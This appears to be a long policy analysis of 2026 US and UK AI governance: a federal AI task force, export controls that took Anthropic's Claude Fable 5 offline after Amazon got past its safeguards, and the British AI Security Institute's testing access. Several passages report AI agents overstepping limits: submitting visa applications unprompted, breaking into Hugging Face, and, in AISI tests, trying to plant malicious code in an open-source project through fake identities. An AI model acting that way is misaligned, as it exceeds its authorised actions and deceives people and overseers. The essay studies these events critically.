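On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). It has 120 days to make recommendations, or until early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

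Within two weeks the task force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In a statement to Axios, it described reporting and fixing incidents as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays the story, adds that it was unclear how officials would monitor compliance or what sanctions they might impose.

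The task force seems to have cited no law for this duty. A president can order federal agencies to act, but he generally needs a statute's authority to impose a new duty on private companies. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of the most powerful models. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

Clayton's remarks suggest that the legal duty didn't exist yet. On 17 October he said the public wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat", but the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). It would have had no need to consider this if companies already had to report. The October statement was most likely a demand worded as an obligation, made while the task force worked out whether and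 how to create a real one.

Clayton's main example was a set of 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted through the State Department's website during tests. One dated from May and the rest from August. The department didn't process any of them, and its systems were not compromised. The case suggests that a rule with a deadline might be useful, since at least one application was months old when the matter became public. It doesn't show that companies hide incidents, because Anthropic had told the department about the applications.

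Existing criminal law may also put some pressure on companies to report incidents. The June order told the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The laws against such break-ins don't require a developer to report its agents' behaviour, and a prosecutor would often have to prove intent, which is difficult when an agent has done something nobody asked for. But a company whose agent has entered a government system unprompted would be wise to report it before the government finds out.

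The task force has also taken up another voluntary commitment, the accord that leading developers signed at the White House in late September. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic took part. The White House's list doesn't include Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, so even the large American companies haven't all made the same commitments.

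Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the appointments show the administration treating model safety as a national security matter that requires discretion and secrecy. He says this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is a partial exception, because consumer protection is a large part of that agency's job. But Toh's description seems broadly right, because an intelligence chief runs the task force and the NSA controls the threshold.

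### Voluntary in form, binding in effect?

Some critics think the American scheme works as a licensing system. Conner calls it "de facto" licensing, and Mondaq describes an order that does not make approval mandatory but seems intended to produce a similar result. Testing this claim requires knowing what a company would lose by refusing, and whether that risk has changed any company's behavior.

The order sets no penalty for companies that stay out. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that these companies may be at a disadvantage when they compete for government contracts, seek federal cybersecurity resources or hope to become trusted partners. This is a prediction by Skadden lawyers advising clients. The loss would matter a great deal to a company with large federal contracts and very little to one that sells only to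 consumers.

The government has also used harsher measures. The Pentagon's label shut Anthropic out of defence contractors' business, and the export-control order kept the company's best models offline for nearly three weeks. Neither could have been a punishment for refusing the framework, which didn't exist yet. But both episodes showed developers that an unhappy administration can seriously damage an AI company without a licensing law. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that officials could use the choice of trusted partners against companies in the same way.

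It's less clear that the pressure has changed anyone's behaviour. De Mooy thinks the companies probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She notes that OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks while the government was developing the framework informally. This suggests the pressure had some effect, but she is inferring the companies' motives, and they had other reasons to cooperate. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview two months before the order. OpenAI had its own rules for dangerous cyber capabilities, and it asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests it did not see government testing as a burden.

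If a company with large federal contracts released a covered model without showing it to the government and faced no consequences, that would suggest the scheme isn't binding. No such case is publicly known, but outsiders can't conclude much from that because they don't know which models are covered or which companies have joined.

The comparison with licensing is also misleading in one respect, because a licensing law would give companies some protection. It would normally state the criteria, require officials to give reasons and allow an appeal. A company that delays a launch after a worried phone call from an official gets none of this, since officially nobody has refused it anything. In that sense, the ban on licensing in section 3(c) may leave the government with more discretion than a modest licensing law would. However, releasing a model without approval is not an offence, so officials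 who want to stop a release need another legal power, and a court can examine whether they have it.

The scheme is voluntary in law but probably close to binding for the few American developers that depend on the government's business or goodwill. Whether it has the same force for other companies is unproven. Even a developer that feels bound still makes many of the decisions about hazards, because the order lets the NSA decide when the government should get early access to a model but doesn't specify which requests the model must refuse or which safeguards it needs. OpenAI, for example, could rate a model Critical under its own rules whether or not the NSA considered it covered. A hospital in Manila might then have to wait months for a model that American hospitals were already using to find flaws in their software, and it would be unable to find out whether the company or the NSA had caused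 the delay.

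## The American order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Ten days after Trump signed an order that did not authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models, his commerce secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The secretary used export-control law, which is much older than the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

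### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's closed programme for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) claims that the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help.

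Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told American officials several times that the release was coming, and that they hadn't objected. Two days later, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic claimed that it had received explicit approval. Neither side seems to have published anything that would show whether officials approved the release or only didn't object.

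Relations were already tense. According to the White House, officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier because a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without needing a threat.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials on Thursday, 11 June, that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. The administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today.

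Officials say they spent hours on Friday, starting early in the day, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But an Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Even by the source's account, more than four hours passed before the formal order, so there was some time to talk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he was making the wrong decision.

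Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, without a licence, and this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

The order's text did not stop Americans from using Fable 5, but in practice it had the result officials had asked for that afternoon. They may have expected this, or they may simply have used the fastest legal tool they had.

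### Treating access as an export

Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

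The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The department's formal reason was the risk of diversion to foreign militaries, while officials told journalists the reason was the bypass. The two reasons are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service would want a way past the safeguards, but Lutnick didn't explain the connection to Anthropic.

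Lawyers objected that the order applied to every foreign national, including Canadians and Germans, although the regulation concerns a list of countries. Mayer Brown's lawyers call that "without precedent".

The other objection is that using a model may not be an export. If Anthropic sent the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a customer in France, that would plausibly be an export of technology. But a French customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

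Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting someone use a model counts as a release. Commerce's best reply is probably that users could distill the model, which means training a rival model on a huge number of its answers. The essay counters that the rules already exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the original source code from it.

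These objections seem strong, especially against the order's worldwide reach, but they aren't conclusive. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the legal theory seems to remain untested.

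### Whether the bypass was dangerous

Anthropic didn't deny that the bypass worked, but argued that the result was harmless because weaker models that anyone could use did the same things. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several of these models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It also reports that every model Anthropic tried, down to its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

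Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had used the model for ordinary defensive work. Her experience advising governments on export controls for such tools gives her opinion some weight, but Anthropic had given her the report.

Officials could reply that the particular flaws were irrelevant. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, and only the safeguards kept the public from using them. Amazon had got past those safeguards within about two days of the launch. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), the administration believed that the method gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. If so, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models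 missed the danger, because it covered only what Amazon had obtained rather than the most that someone could obtain.

Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as well as the dangerous ones. It called these harmless blocked requests a "safety margin". A user who gets past the classifier may therefore have only got a harmless request through. Anthropic put every bypass of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category.

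This is a sensible way to design a filter, so one failure is weak evidence that the filter fails generally. But outsiders can't check it without knowing where the margin ends and the dangerous requests begin, and Anthropic drew both lines. The government's best evidence would be a single case in which the bypass produced something weaker models could not. It has published no such case, and the NSA's review remains private. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about what Amazon found. It is less clear whether Anthropic should have paused the model for a few days while everyone checked, because on that Friday nobody could be sure how far the method reached.

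The government's remedy also didn't fit the problem very well. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, and the order let him keep his access. A rule about nationality makes sense if the threat is a foreign intelligence service, but such services can usually find an American to get access for them.

### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday, 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The partners were more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter listed them in an annex, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according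 to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Access to it no longer required a licence, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, so the government kept some influence over who got the model.

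Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier, which Anthropic had trained in close cooperation with the government. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. But an attacker can retry, and if 1% of independent attempts got through, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic would reply that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The safety of the filter therefore depends more on that claim than on the percentage.

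The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, particularly in routine coding and debugging. When this happens, the user sees a notice and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already set a wider safety margin than at any earlier launch, and customers had complained about it. It then widened the margin further to block what was, by its own account, routine defensive work that many weaker models could also do.

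Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to any later model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, before release, with Anthropic staff to help. It promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, share its intelligence about misuse before publishing it, and supply a large amount of computing power for government testing and research. The computing power is valuable to a centre with CAISI's budget, but it makes CAISI more dependent on a company it tests.

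These promises look more like conditions in Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw and DW summarised, than in Anthropic's post, where they look voluntary. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not keep its commitments.

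### What CAISI is supposed to have said

In its post on the model's return, Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is the clearest case since 2024 of a company citing a state tester's endorsement, because the quote judges how good the safeguards are. In 2024 Anthropic had mentioned only that government testers had examined its model, and in 2025 OpenAI relayed AISI's view that its safeguards had improved.

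Neither CAISI nor NIST appears to have published the statement, a report of the tests or any figures from them. The closest official comment is from Lutnick, who wrote in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". That is an approval, but it comes from a politician and doesn't mention CAISI or describe how strong the safeguards are.

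Anthropic probably didn't invent the endorsement. It would have been extremely reckless to make a false claim about a Commerce Department body on the day the department let the company's product back online. But CAISI's silence doesn't confirm the wording, because its parent department had just settled an embarrassing dispute and had little reason to reopen it over an adjective. The researchers may have said exactly this, or something narrower in a long meeting.

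Even if the wording is exact, it conveys little, because it omits the standard of comparison (other companies' safeguards, or what a determined attacker could overcome), how long the researchers tried and how often they succeeded. It also attributes the opinion to "researchers" at CAISI, who can hold an opinion that the centre hasn't adopted. Anthropic gave its readers only the conclusion, whereas AISI and its American counterpart had covered questions like these in their 2024 reports and warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was fit for release.

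The sentence is also awkward for the government because, read naturally, it covers the old safeguards as well as the new ones. If CAISI's researchers thought the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, then specialists inside the Commerce Department disagreed with at least part of the case for the department's own order. The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw worth fixing. A published report would have helped everyone judge whether the order was an overreaction, but the department that issued the order was also the one that would have had to publish the report.

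Anthropic had good commercial reasons to quote the praise. It had filed confidentially to go public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that investors would worry about a government that could switch off the company's products. Praise from a government tester helps ease that worry, whether or not CAISI meant it to.

### A proposed scale for bypasses

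Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of any agreed way to describe how bad a bypass is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began to draft a severity scale. The June proposal scores a bypass on four criteria:

- **Capability gain**: how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth**: how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
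- **Ease of weaponization**: how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack.
- **Discoverability**: how easily someone can find or learn the technique.

The post didn't explain how to combine the four scores, which could matter a great deal. Suppose an assessor scores each criterion from one to five and gives Amazon's bypass a one for capability gain, a one for breadth, and a four for each of the other two, because it was simple and people found it quickly. These scores are invented, but Anthropic might accept them. They add up to 10 out of a possible 20, which looks like a moderate problem, but multiply to 16 out of a possible 625, which looks negligible. Multiplying makes more sense for a bypass that gives an attacker no new ability, since it isn't dangerous however easy it is to find and use. An official who thinks an easy bypass is a sign of worse ones to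 come would rather add the scores.

The first criterion also reflects Anthropic's position in the June argument, because it measures a bypass against what weaker models can already do. Officials had rejected that comparison on 12 June. I think the comparison is reasonable, but if the government adopts the scale, it will have accepted a standard that Anthropic drafted and by which the order against Anthropic probably looks mistaken.

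Anthropic promised to begin preliminary countermeasures immediately for the most severe class of bypass, giving the example of one that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. Officials who had wanted a model taken offline within 90 minutes would surely want to act before attackers were using a bypass that way.

### An American dispute and a worldwide rule

Anthropic had judged that Fable 5, with its safeguards, was fit for general release. The Commerce Department overrode that judgment, and the company then wrote a stricter rule to get the model back online. The rule now applies to everyone who uses Fable 5. Although Anthropic wrote the filter, a programmer in Lagos can have a harmless debugging request sent to an older model because of negotiations in Washington that included no Nigerian official.

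The final rule is fairer than the order in one respect, because the order singled out foreigners, while the classifier treats a programmer in Lagos the same as one in Chicago. But the programmer in Chicago has a member of Congress who can ask questions about the rule. Semafor reported that European officials and other American allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercuts global safety and governance.

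The influence was mutual. Anthropic came out of the dispute with a government compliment to quote, a role in designing the industry's standards, and closer ties to the officials who would review its next model. The government got earlier access and a company with a strong reason to cooperate. Each side could use the other's authority afterwards, which may partly explain why they settled so quickly.

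### The argument over process

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. After the settlement, it asked for "a durable, transparent process" that would give cyber defenders and others some certainty about access, with rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

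The administration defended the order mainly by citing urgency and Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said officials had issued it reluctantly after Amodei refused to act (Fortune, 2026), and senior officials called it a last resort. They had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the June order, and they thought the company had not taken them seriously. Sources close to Anthropic deny that it ever refused to fix a problem. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the administration, so the concern wasn't only due to Trump officials disliking the company.

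Urgency is a good reason to let officials act before a hearing. If a bypass did give the public a powerful hacking tool, a hearing three weeks later would be useless. But a law could allow an emergency order and still require officials to show the company their evidence within days, state what would end the order and let a court review it. These requirements would not have slowed Lutnick down on the Friday, and Anthropic would have known by the following week what it had to fix and how the fix would be judged.

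On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for much of this information (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They wanted to know who had evaluated the models, whether Commerce had tested rival models by the same standard, and what criteria it would use to lift the controls. They also asked whether it had consulted and given public notice, as the statute requires before it controls an emerging technology. When the controls ended, it still wasn't clear which changes had satisfied the department.

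Anthropic asks for transparency and fair procedure from government, but its own conduct falls somewhat short of that principle. The public learned from Reuters about the conditions in Lutnick's last letter, and Anthropic's post presented them as a partnership. A user who thinks Fable 5 blocks too much has no published criteria to cite and nobody independent to appeal to.

### The five questions

Anthropic set the threshold for releasing Fable 5, and the administration then applied a stricter one that it never published. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and that rival models were below that level. The NSA's classified threshold was still weeks from completion, so officials relied on their own judgment.

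Anthropic, AISI and American testers examined the safeguards before the launch. Amazon found the bypass, the NSA reviewed Amazon's report, and CAISI tested the safeguards again during the talks. The government's earlier testing did not protect Anthropic once officials changed their minds.

The commerce secretary used his power to overrule Anthropic. The company declined an informal request on Friday afternoon, and by that evening it had received a legal order backed by criminal penalties.

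Lutnick's first letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained and published it four days later. Anthropic could contest the order in talks and in the press, and an American customer could sue. Foreign users, the only people whose access the order prohibited, could at most complain to their own governments, which also had no say in the order.

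## Washington's request to keep models from British testers

Foreign governments had no say in the June order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, but Britain had its own information about the model. The House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the record of a debate four days after the order, quotes a minister as saying that AISI could examine both Mythos and Fable before their release, which few other organisations could do. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, notes that AISI was also the only non-American body allowed to assess the safety of the first Mythos model. AISI lost some of this access in September, and the White House seems to have been at least partly responsible.

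### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had declined to give the model to AISI for testing, although similar American organisations had received it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

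Anthropic's exclusion of AISI is well established. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had "made clear at the time of the release" that no organisation outside the United States had the model. ITPro quoted the letter on 25 September. De Zoete's account makes the decision look less like a snub to AISI, because Anthropic had excluded every other foreign organisation too.

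Some British officials suspected that the American administration had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but nobody confirmed this, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika's Russian-language account of the Financial Times story. Anthropic declined to comment. The week before, it had said it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners at home and abroad access as quickly as possible.

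Washington may not have needed to make a special request. Since the June dispute, Anthropic had been consulting the government about which foreign partners could have Mythos 5, and it may have treated the next version the same way. That is a guess, but it fits Anthropic's statement and de Zoete's letter.

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a fear among officials in London that this was the start of a trend and that only Washington would get to review frontier models. In August, the Cabinet Office had reportedly ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean for Britain. When Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about the report in the Commons, Andy Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also make the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges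 AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier, but Astra is OpenAI's model, and the question was about Anthropic.

### The request and its reversal

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber policy. CNA, relaying a Reuters story, describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. They said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that "they're American companies" and that this had been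 the policy for every new frontier model.

All the sources for this account are anonymous. According to Business Standard, they include a British official who confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond. Publicly, the British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. Still, accounts from three unnamed people in or near two governments are decent evidence that the request existed, particularly since one of them was defending it. There is less evidence about how far the companies complied.

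The official's claim about "every" new model is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra before its release. Both could be true if American agencies finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it too. In that case, Washington was asking to test models first, which sounds much milder than a ban.

Letting American agencies test first can still leave AISI very little time before launch. If a developer has a model ready 35 days before the launch and American agencies use the full 30 days that Trump's June order allows, AISI gets five days. AISI says even quick automated tests take a week or two, including checking and reporting. The developer could postpone the launch but has a commercial reason not to. Once the model is on sale, AISI can use the public version like any other customer, but it still needs the developer to supply a version without safeguards.

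The stated reason for the request has some merit. AISI often runs models with their safeguards off, and in July some of its tests went wrong. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created false online identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. AISI found no real-world harm, but an American official might reasonably want to know what a new model can do before a foreign agency runs it without safeguards.

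However, OpenAI had a worse accident during its own testing that month, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, so the risk is not limited to foreign testers. The remark about American companies is a claim that the home state comes first, which isn't really a security argument either.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could now give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives and both companies again did not immediately respond to requests for comment. If the report is right, the companies regained permission to share their models with AISI but were not required to do so.

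Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's access returned after 17 days. That figure is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the interruption itself may have been shorter or much longer. If it began with Mythos 5.1, it lasted about 40 days.

### What access AISI has had since

AISI's Zero Energy report of December is the best public evidence that access resumed. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards required OpenAI's cooperation, and AISI published the results within weeks of the model's release. OpenAI was clearly still working with the institute, but a report published after the release doesn't prove that AISI had the model beforehand.

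No public statement seems to settle whether Anthropic ever gave AISI Mythos 5.1. The institute's list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, shows no test of a new American model between 28 September, when AISI published a study of Astra, and 26 October. A post from 23 October concerns Anthropic's Mythos 5, but it examines why that model misbehaved in July. Anthropic did share data that AISI used in a letter to the prime minister in late November, so the two had not fallen out.

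The government rarely announces which models AISI has, so this silence means less than it otherwise would. In January an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3. The minister responsible for AI replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that the government does not give "a running commentary" on such tests. But it did mention the Astra test in September, when it faced awkward questions about Mythos 5.1.

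Some secrecy about unreleased products is reasonable, but Parliament can't easily check what ministers claim about AISI's access. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to answer his committee's request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when members would be away.

### Why a request was enough

A company could always refuse to give AISI a model. The events of September showed that AISI can also lose access to a willing company's models, because the company has to consider the government of the country where it does most of its work.

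Nobody has reported a legal penalty for refusing the White House's request. But both companies had seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic's best models offline in June, and Anthropic was preparing to go public. Refusing the White House would have risked more than the companies stood to gain by satisfying a British research institute. AISI's expertise gave it little protection, since none of the reported reasons for the request concerned the quality of its work.

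This also matters to countries without a comparable institute. CEPA observes that governments don't want to depend on the companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. AISI offers them a partial alternative because it publishes many of its results. But if Washington can decide when AISI sees a model, these countries may have to wait for AISI's results until American agencies have finished their own assessments.

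### Ministers and the promised law

Labour's election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a LabourList opinion piece from December 2025, complained that more than a year had passed without a bill.

Ministers had meanwhile been noncommittal. In July 2025, when an MP asked about statutory powers for AISI, Clark (2025) answered for the government in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. This makes sense when a bank uses a model to assess loans, because a regulator already supervises the bank, but it does little to stop criminals from using the model to break into the bank. A week later another minister, Twycross (2025), wrote that the government intended to legislate on AI, but that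 any law had to fit within a broader global approach to AI security.

Kanishka Narayan went slightly further on 8 July 2026, when he said he was "not at all ruling out" putting AISI's testing on a statutory footing at some point (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). eWEEK reported this in August as a sign that Britain was weighing a law, but it relied on the July testimony, which Narayan gave before AISI lost any access. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ask him whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face break-in and whether he was considering additional statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

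The British government responded in October mostly with guidance and money. On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph report, AISI published which technical practices it thought frontier developers most urgently needed and how it would develop them with industry. On 24 October the government promised AISI an extra £120 million, nearly twice its annual budget of £66 million. It promised another £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

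The money should help AISI keep good staff and do work that companies find useful, which gives the companies a reason to keep cooperating. But it can't get AISI access to a model that the White House has asked a company to withhold.

### The letter of 29 November

AISI's two directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and he had them publish the letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They were worried about AI companies using their models to build the next ones, a process that might eventually continue without people. They believed, though they were still "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. They wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s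 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

The letter also matters for testing. According to a Russian-language summary in Inc. Russia, AISI observed that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often can't check whether they keep to their own limits. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Testing in the last few weeks before launch comes late for these models, and a model that is never released may not be tested at all.

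Much of the evidence behind AISI's warning to the prime minister came from the developers, who chose what to share. OpenAI's figures, for example, show that its average researcher directs AI agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year. AISI acknowledged that many of these figures were the companies' internal estimates. A company might exaggerate them to impress investors or play them down to avoid regulation, and AISI would have trouble detecting either.

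AISI promised draft voluntary standards for the industry within weeks. They would cover the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management.

Burnham responded with several measures, but none included a legal power to test models. He announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He also asked the companies to be transparent, offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, and opened AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

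In the same announcement, the government promised to pass a cyber security bill that does impose duties. It requires data centres and essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A water company that suffered an AI-assisted attack would have to tell the government about it, while the developer of the model could still decline to let AISI test the next version. The government can be sure of its authority over the water company because the company operates in Britain.

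### Arguments over a legal power to test

Narayan defended the voluntary system by saying that it worked. He told the committee that no country, at least outside the United States, obtained unreleased models by statute. Britain was the only country besides the United States that could test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and it had won this access through "capability, not statute". He wanted to judge any change by whether it would produce a better outcome.

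This was a sensible argument in July, but it depended on Britain continuing to get the models. He had already called the access "very tenuous", and within two months there was a model that AISI did not get. That removes the main reason for leaving the system alone, though it doesn't show that a law would have done better.

A law could also improve the access AISI already gets. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, said that AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of GPT-5.5's final configuration. It had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the companies had given it so little time. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. If time is the problem, Parliament could set a minimum testing period so that AISI would not have to negotiate one before each launch.

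A statutory duty would also apply to developers that don't volunteer. Narayan listed three companies that give AISI access, and neither xAI nor Meta was among them. The duty would also make AISI more independent, because a tester that a company can drop has some reason to be tactful in what it publishes. There is no sign that AISI has held back criticism for this reason.

Some campaigners want much more than access. ControlAI, a British campaign group, proposes a regulator that would license frontier developers before, during and after development and prohibit certain capabilities. The LabourList article proposes making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and suggests AISI as the regulator. Under either plan, a public body would decide which models companies may build, which is very different from AISI's current role.

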